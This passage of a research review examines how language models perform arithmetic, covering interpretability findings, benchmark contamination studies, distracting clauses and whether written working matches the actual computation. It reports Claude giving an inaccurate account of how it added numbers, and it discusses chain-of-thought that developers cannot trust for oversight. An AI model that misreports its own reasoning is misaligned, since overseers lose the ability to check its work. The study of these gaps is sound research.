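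Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, three of them transformers. All five learned the single steps but failed when they had to repeat them on grids larger than those in training, so the layout alone was not enough. Transformers can still succeed at a fixed length when the digits are written in a row. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues (2024), who raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the digits, adding layers and starting with easier problems.

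The experiments cover only binary numbers. Wei expects decimal multiplication to need a more elaborate encoding but to stay local. Both positions support giving the network smaller steps with their inputs nearby. Chain-of-thought partly does this, and Mohsenvand's grid does it completely.

### Ways of looking inside a language model

Pretrained models are much larger than these networks and learn from ordinary text. Nobody chose the method they use for arithmetic, but researchers have several ways to identify it.

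| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Fit a simple formula that reads a quantity from internal values | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Frequency analysis | Look for patterns that repeat as the input number rises | Similar values recur, say, every ten numbers | Whether the remainder can be read from them |
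| Patching | Copy internal values from one problem into a run on another | Those values influence the answer | How the model computed them |
| Removal | Switch off chosen neurons | The model depends on those neurons | What they compute |
| Steering | Set internal values to stand for a chosen number | The model responds to that pattern | Whether the pattern matters as much at its normal strength |
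| Tracing | Follow influences from the question to the answer for one prompt | One plausible route | Whatever the tracing tool misses, and other prompts |

The stronger studies combine several of these.

### Numbers as angles

Adding angles on a clock face with ten hours gives the last digit of a sum. Each hour covers 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, so the hand lands on 5, the last digit of 15.

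*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports evidence of such clocks in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent a number by its position on several circles, divided into 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours, and on a straight line that tracks its size. Each hour on the 100-hour circle is 3.6 degrees, so 7 + 8 becomes 25.2 + 28.8 = 54 degrees, which is the position of 15.

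The 100-hour circle could in principle handle sums below 100 alone, but it puts 15 only 3.6 degrees from 14 and 16. On the two-hour circle, 15 is directly opposite both. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the small circles exist to separate neighbouring numbers in this way, but it calls the question open.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the models use these circles. They replaced GPT-J's internal values for a number with a reconstruction made from only the line and four circles, then measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For addition, the reconstruction had an effect of 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original values and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. For multiplication by 1.5, the general-purpose summary had a larger effect than the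 reconstruction (6.65 against 5.16), so multiplication probably also relies on something else.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 then build the circles for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn them into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The circles for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

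*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 circles it uses for bare sums, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it also represents months on a 12-part circle, which it could have turned to find the answer. When the researchers patched values from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14.

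They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. Different groups of these neurons handle different circles. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model tended towards answers one away from the right one. That fits the parity pattern that Bolton and colleagues saw in one model's wrong products.

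The patching also distinguished errors in addition from errors in converting the sum to a month. Llama had computed the right sum in 63% of the month questions it answered wrongly. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could reach 30 internally and then fail to convert 30 to June.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the answer by setting the circles to a different sum, but only when they increased the signal to ten times its normal strength. The circles may not be the whole mechanism, and Goodfire describes the account as incomplete.

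Finding circles in a model is weaker evidence than showing that it uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different kinds of language models develop the same repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A probe needs these patterns to read remainders from a model, but models with nearly identical patterns can differ greatly in how well their remainders can be read.

### Many partial rules

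Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different account by studying single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on all four basic operations. They concluded that the models combine many rough rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following one algorithm or recalling stored answers.

One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron acts as a simple rule that can't determine the answer alone, but several together can. For example, if one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours 140 to 165, only 158 gets support from all three.

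About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a recognisable rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with other rules still contributing to the answer.

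Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. Those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the categories, so a neuron may fit a label without working as the label suggests. The test for a match was also loose, requiring only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the rule.

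The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it also detects one position on the ten-hour clock. Similarly, a rule about ranges resembles a coarse reading of the 100-hour clock. It is still unclear how much of a model's arithmetic is organised calculation on circles and how much is a set of loosely related rules, and the answer could differ between operations and models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also describes a unified explanation as still missing.

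These studies cover a narrow range of numbers and models. The numbers were short enough to fit in one token, so the clocks don't explain how a model carries from one token to the next in a 60-digit sum. Models such as Gemma 2, which split numbers into single digits, must need some further method to combine the digits. The largest model in the studies of circles and rules has 70 billion parameters. Work in 2026 has mostly added detail about Llama 3.1 8B. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning this model sharpened the base-10 circles it already had. It is unknown whether GPT-6 or Claude Fable adds in the same way.

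### Claude's two paths

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. One path estimates that the sum is about 92, while another works out that its last digit is exactly 5, and together they give 95. The second path relies on the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The component that holds this fact is also used outside explicit addition problems. It was active when the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with the component for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

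When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Tracing showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, by trial and correction. A model's later explanation of a direct answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached it.

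According to Anthropic, tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and the tools can introduce patterns that are not in the model. Understanding the trace of one prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

### One token per number

If numbers are hard for language models because tokenizers split them up, one remedy is a better encoding. Kreitner and colleagues, who found commercial models using thousands of tokens on a single calculation, propose BitTokens, which represent each number as a single token made of its binary digits.

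Most computers use this format for decimals. It has 64 bits, with one for the sign, 11 for the exponent (the power of 2) and 52 for the digits. The number 268, for example, is 1.046875 × 2⁸, so the exponent field records the 8 and the digit field records 0.046875, which is 000011 in binary followed by zeros. BitTokens also include the number's reciprocal in the same 64-bit format, which makes division easier to learn. The network writes a number by predicting all 64 bits at once.

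Kreitner and colleagues also considered encoding numbers as angles on several circles, as pretrained models seem to do. This makes addition simple, because the network can rotate each circle separately without carrying between them. They prove that a network that can read each circle only to limited precision cannot multiply this way, because every circle of the product can depend on several circles of both factors. The network has to convert the angles to digits, multiply, carry, and convert the result back to angles. Taking logarithms first makes multiplication easy but addition hard, and their attempts to combine the two encodings failed. Encoding numbers as separate bits avoids the conversion, since the product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1, and the exponents of two factors add.

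Small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on a mix of arithmetic and ordinary text became almost perfect at comparison, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division when they used BitTokens, with no loss in text prediction. Models using FoNE, an earlier encoding based on angles, learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, as the proof would suggest.

BitTokens pack a number into one token, which removes the problem of aligning digits, but they did worse than ordinary digit tokens at calculating the mean of a list. A model that writes an answer digit by digit gets a new forward pass for each digit, while a single-token model has to compute the whole answer in one. None of the encodings made these small models good at powers or standard deviations, which take several operations in sequence.

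The format also holds only 15 to 17 significant digits, so a 60-digit sum would still need several tokens or another tool. Rounding in the same format caused the error in the answer key for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 in the 2025 web test. Kreitner and colleagues have not yet tried BitTokens in a large model or on word problems, where the model would also have to recognise numbers in running text and decide how many digits to report.

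## Familiar problems with changed numbers and wording

Studies of model internals rarely cover the commercial models that most people use, but anyone can change a problem and see how a model's answers change. If a model works from the quantities it is given, it should do just as well when the warehouse problem is about pencils instead of pens. Changing 3,847 boxes to 3,912 changes the answer to 786,312 but not the method. A model that had learned the wording of one problem could do well on the original and badly on close variations of it.

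A lower score on the altered problems does not by itself show that the model had memorized the originals. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, an added detail may mislead the model, and any two sets of questions give slightly different scores by chance, so each explanation needs to be tested separately.

### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. One question describes a collection of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls are in a tube that brings the total to 62 toys. The answer is 14. The template replaces the numbers and names with variables, and a program fills in new values that still make sense. The researchers made 50 variants of each question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on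 them using a prompt with eight worked examples.

They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. In a separate set of questions, they added a clause irrelevant to the answer. The table shows some of the results.

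| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen GSM8K questions in training. They concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile and perhaps closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to real logic.

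The columns of the table support that conclusion to different degrees. The second column is the real test of familiarity, and its drops are small, with almost none for GPT-4o. The third column contains harder problems, so some decline is expected. Arithmetic errors explain only part of that decline. In Gemma 2 9B's written working, 98.3% of the calculations were right on the ordinary variants and 97.1% on the hardest ones. If the harder questions took eight calculations instead of four, these errors alone would reduce its accuracy from 79% to about 67%, but it fell to 42%. The rest of the drop presumably came from setting up longer problems wrongly.

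### Chance and larger numbers

Two scores on a 100-question test can differ by several points through chance alone. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) calculated in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that if a model answers 79% of questions correctly, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3 points, less than independent questions would produce. The sets share the same 100 templates, which keeps their difficulty similar.

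When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful because different versions of the same model have identical published scores on the variants. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version both score 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The two versions of Llama 3 8B both score 74.6%. Most likely, someone copied a result into the wrong row.

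Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they hold a different view of reasoning, in which a system that understands a question should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. For them, any variation therefore counts against the model. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is a reasonable measure of reliability, but a model can fail it through occasional mistakes without having memorised anything.

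Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the original models, all open-weight and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their statistical model gives each of the 100 questions its own difficulty, because results on the 50 variants of a question are not independent. A language model that misunderstands one variant will probably misunderstand the others.

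Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for only eight models. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold produces one false positive on average even when there is no real difference, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a significant drop.

The other models may still have been affected. Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a drop of the average size. But the lower scores of 19 out of 20 models are weaker evidence than they seem, because every model answered the same questions. If the variants happened to be slightly harder than the originals, nearly every model would do worse on them.

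The variants were slightly harder because their numbers were larger. The original toys question has 62 toys and 14 balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 Mini, if it always chose the right operations, would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but the estimate covers only one template.

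Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the whole dataset, although the original study had concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. To measure its effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits. The toys question scores about 5.1 with its original numbers and 7.8 with 80 blocks, 45 animals, 60 rings and 300 toys in total. Once they allowed for this measure, the drop remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B, but not for the other four models.

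The rerun also supports the suspicion about the copied scores. Gemma 7B fell from 48.0% to 47.7% in the rerun, compared with a fall from 50% to 25.6% in the original study. The base version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points, where the original study had shown a gain.

Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses or the harder versions, and they included no commercial models and no models newer than those in the original study. Their results therefore weaken the claim about changed names and numbers but do not address the largest drops in the table.

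### What running code repairs

Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt to see whether the remaining drops depended on the form of the answer. One version reworded the solutions, and another put them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two more asked for a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. The effect of the answer's form was clearest in Phi-2.

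| Phi-2's worked examples | Original questions | Variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 |
| Reworded | 45.0% | 37.0% | −8.0 |
| Reworded, with headings | 63.0% | 46.0% | −17.0 |
| Python | 63.0% | 66.6% | +3.6 |
| Python, with headings | 66.0% | 63.8% | −2.2 |

When Phi-2 used Python, its accuracy no longer dropped significantly on the variants, and the size of the numbers no longer predicted its errors. The simplest explanation is that Phi-2 could set up the variants but not calculate the answers. Switching to code could also have stopped it from repeating a solution it had memorised in prose, so the experiment does not rule out memorisation.

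Gemma 2B's accuracy still dropped with the reworded examples, from 21.0% to 10.9%, but not when the examples listed the given quantities under headings. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral dropped only with the standard wording, which suggests that they rely partly on learned patterns or are just sensitive to format. The base version of Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when the examples were in reworded prose, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, so its smaller drop under that prompt is not evidence of sounder reasoning.

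Much larger numbers can also affect how a model sets up a problem. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called GSM-Ranges by changing the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions that involve only whole numbers and no division. About 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. GSM-Ranges has six levels of 5,000 questions each. At the first level, the new numbers have as many digits as the old ones. At the sixth, they lie between one and ten million. In one question, for example, a dance teacher gives 3,124,213 classes every weekday.

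To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python, keeping its logic and correcting any miscopied numbers. If the program printed the right answer, they counted the mistake as an execution error. Otherwise, they counted it as a logical error, which in practice means a set-up error. A manual check of 200 solutions found that 197 were classified correctly. The table shows the share of solutions with each kind of error.

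| Model | Set-up errors, same size | Set-up errors, millions | Execution errors, same size | Execution errors, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini (100 questions per level) | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

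Larger numbers mostly caused execution errors, which an interpreter would fix. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.9% of the hardest questions wrong, and perfect calculation would have reduced that to 17.3%. But set-up errors, which an interpreter would not fix, also increased in all the smaller models, even though the structure of the questions had not changed.

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that training problems contain few large numbers. Most of the increase in set-up errors came before the numbers passed 10,000, which fits that idea, since numbers beyond some size may all be about equally unfamiliar. Implausible details, such as a teacher having three million classes a day, might also make a model less likely to settle on the correct reading of the question.

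Large numbers made the correct method less likely on any one attempt, but the models could usually still find it when given many attempts. With one attempt, Gemma 2 2B set up 74 of 100 questions correctly when the numbers were the original size and 59 when they were in the millions. With 48 attempts, it found the correct set-up at least once for 92 questions at the original size and 94 with numbers in the millions.

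o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no trend in either kind of error, but it wrote twice as much for the largest numbers, 580 tokens on average against 288. At this level of difficulty, longer working was enough to absorb the extra arithmetic.

### Newly written questions

Changing only the numbers in a question leaves its wording intact, so a model could still recognise the template. Unpublished questions are a stronger test for contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new questions, called GSM1k, written by people without help from language models.

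A lower score on the new test is informative only if that test is no harder than GSM8K. The question writers matched the number of steps, and the researchers discarded questions until the sizes of the answers matched too, which avoids the problem of larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Given four GSM8K questions and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was no harder and may have been slightly easier.

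The largest drops in score on the new questions were about 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation 0.36). This suggests partial memorisation, though it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

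Contamination inflated these scores but does not fully explain them. Phi-2 lost 6% on the new questions in GSM1k but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is 25 times its size. The answers in GSM1k are no larger than those in GSM8K, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain the loss. Phi-2 therefore seems to have memorised some questions and to be poor at arithmetic with larger numbers, and GSM-Symbolic measured both weaknesses at once.

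Among the Mistral models, only the largest had no gap. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They thought a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen the test matters little. This would also explain why GPT-4o and o1-mini lost no accuracy in GSM-Symbolic.

Later tests avoid the problem by generating new questions for every run. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, from sums and sorting to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems for each task. Of the 101 models tested, even Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 56.2% on the hardest group of tasks. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's fell by 44.0%.

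Memorised answers can't have produced these scores. The low scores also aren't a sign of earlier contamination, because the test has no familiar version to compare them with. They mostly show that models have difficulty carrying out long procedures in text, as Tong and colleagues found with their algorithmic problems.

### Irrelevant details

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by far the most in GSM-Symbolic. Neither chance nor arithmetic explains the drop, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, a shopper buys school supplies that come to $291 at today's prices, with a remark that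 prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

These are errors in setting up the calculation, so an interpreter would also have calculated 185. Examples didn't help much either. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved variants of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, and most models still used the clause in their calculations. Eight solved questions that each contained an irrelevant clause did not change Llama 3 8B's score and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

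*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) objects that people rarely mention a detail for no reason, and supports the objection with an experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so it used 945 new ones written by Claude. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

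One clause that passed was a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more, in a question about a smaller order. One that failed was a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could change the total. Clauses like this make the question unclear, so a model that acts on them has not obviously reasoned badly.

The audit also has weaknesses. A language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have favoured those that language models can easily ignore. A second model kept 36% of the clauses where the first kept 12%, and the two often disagreed, although the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With only 117 questions, the audit could also have missed a true loss of around four points. Ambiguity doesn't excuse every mistake in the original study, since small kiwis still count towards the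 total and the shopper's question was about what to pay now.

In a controlled comparison, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added a misleading clause to some questions and a harmless remark containing the same number to others. When models wrote out their working, the harmless remark lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the misleading clause by about twice as much. Similar remarks without digits had no measurable effect, so the extra text was not the problem. Roughly half of the loss from the misleading clause came from the presence of an unused number, and the rest from wording that seemed to call for an operation.

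Distracting details hurt reasoning models less than ordinary ones, but reasoning models still lose accuracy in some settings. In *DAGGER* (2026), which tested mostly small models on word problems in Bangla, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when the problems contained distracting details. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. The most harmful details were quantities that belonged to someone or something other than the subject of the question. Larger models also have trouble in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often changed their reasoning to include an irrelevant number in school problems.

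## Whether the written steps are correct

Almost every score so far depends on the final answer, which can be right even when the working is wrong. In the pens problem, a model could write 230,720 instead of 230,820 for the second product and 30,876 instead of 30,776 for the third. The two errors cancel out, so the total is still 1,030,996 pens and the answer 773,247.

A person or another model has to check ordinary written reasoning, and both make mistakes. Researchers have therefore turned to invented word problems and puzzles in which a program can check every step.

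### Word problems that a program can check

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a set of math problems called iGSM, modelled on GSM8K. A program first sets which quantities depend on which and then generates the question, so it has a full record of the correct steps. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy.

One iGSM problem, slightly reworded, is about manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have? The correct working takes five steps:

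```
ilea per manatee     = 18
manatees per marsh   = 3 + 18 = 21
glands per manatee   = 21
organs per manatee   = 21 + 18 = 16
organs per marsh     = 21 × 16 = 14
```

Ye and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, only on problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and many that were longer than any it had trained on. Problems with exactly 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, far more than the model could have memorised.

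The model also left out irrelevant quantities such as the walruses almost every time. Before the model had written anything, Ye and colleagues could use a probe to identify from its internal values which quantities the solution would need. They concluded that the model planned its solutions, but they did not extend the finding to large models such as GPT-4.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) followed the same training recipe but scored the answer and the steps separately. Its checker tests whether each step uses only quantities defined earlier, takes the right inputs and has correct arithmetic, and whether the solution ends with the requested quantity.

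A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. If the fourth line of the manatee problem mistakenly added the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the 18 ilea, it would still give 16, because there are 21 of each.

The model was trained only on valid working, for problems with at most 15 operations. The table shows its results on 4,096 problems of each length.

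| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid working. In 352, the checker could not parse the text. In another 377, the text looked fine but at least one step used the wrong quantity. The final answer was still correct in 234 of those 377 because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result, and in 119 because a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the mistake. The checker found no arithmetic errors in any of the 750 solutions.

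Wrong steps probably lead to right answers more often modulo 23 than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and zeros are common. About 15% of the answers are zero.

The result also depends on the model. At 23 operations, 39.7% of the solutions from Puduppully and colleagues' model had both a right answer and valid working, compared with the 76.8% Ye and colleagues reported. A second run of the same recipe was ten points less accurate. The proportion of right answers that had valid working was steadier, at 68% to 71% across three runs.

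### Working borrowed from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues then trained one model on problems paired with the right answer but the written steps of an unrelated problem. They trained others on steps in which the words and numbers of the first sentences were in random order, and another to give only the answer.

| Working in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
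| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with borrowed working never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. The model that wrote no working (last row) did slightly better, so the borrowed steps probably contributed nothing and the network found the answers internally. The result therefore probably doesn't show that the content of the working is irrelevant. Almost half of the familiar problems needed four operations or fewer, and both models got nearly all of those right. On longer problems both fell to about 15%, the score a program would get by always answering zero.

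With 30% of the sentences scrambled, no solution passed the checker, but accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, three times that of the model that wrote no working. The other sentences were intact, and the scrambled ones still contained the right names and values. Written working can therefore help a model even when it is not a valid derivation.

### Short solutions and planning

Ye and colleagues' argument that the model planned its solutions rested partly on how short they were. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training examples were also as short as possible. When they trained a model on examples that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems left out everything irrelevant, compared with 99.9% after training on the short examples.

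The questions may also have made planning look easier than it is. In training, every question asked for the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depends on. A model that always worked towards the end of the chain would therefore appear to be selecting the steps the question needs. To test for this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, a question about salivary glands makes the last two steps unnecessary.

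In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contained an unneeded quantity rose from 1.3% to 9.6% at 20 operations. Most of the extra quantities were steps toward answering the old question, so the model had evidently learned to work to the end of the chain. But about 90% of these solutions still contained nothing unnecessary, so that tendency doesn't explain everything, and Ye and colleagues' interpretation could still be partly right. Their probe is separate evidence, which Puduppully and colleagues did not retest.

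### What invalid working leaves open

A model may have reasoned usefully even if its written solution is invalid. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this, since they measured the text and not the computation behind it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning takes place mainly in a model's internal values and that the text reports only part of it. Wang cites experiments in which researchers could use those values to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing out its reasoning. Similarly, when Claude explained its own addition, it described carrying a 1, but tracing its computation did not find that step.

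Wang presents this as a default assumption with exceptions, such as tasks that force a model to write down intermediate results. Longer iGSM problems seem to be among these exceptions. A small network can answer a four-operation problem internally, but beyond about ten operations it needs usable written steps.

The size of these models limits what they can show about commercial systems. They have 124 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has over 500 times as many, and they were trained only on iGSM. A larger model might make fewer wrong steps, or it might more easily find the answer internally and write steps that don't reflect how it did so. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating in either direction. They cite a 2022 study in which Uesato and colleagues had people mark errors in solutions to GSM8K problems. Models trained on final answers alone were about as accurate as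 models trained on the steps, but more of their right answers came from wrong steps.

This matters to developers who read a model's working to check for errors or misbehaviour. The iGSM models were trained only on valid examples, with no incentive to hide anything, yet their working became less trustworthy on problems longer than those in training.

### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

Puzzles can test longer procedures because a simulator can check each move. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles to study reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight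 take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In the other puzzles, the model had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, or get actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor could be with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too.

On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning enabled almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. They did better than the same models without reasoning on problems of medium difficulty, but both failed completely on harder ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they were far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

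A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 0.5% of the time and never recovers. It would solve five disks 86% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In practice, the error rate per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, since Claude made more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

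Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. They saw this as a sign of a deeper limitation. But if a model already has the right method and makes mistakes in carrying it out, giving it the method shouldn't help much.

### A reply that began as a joke

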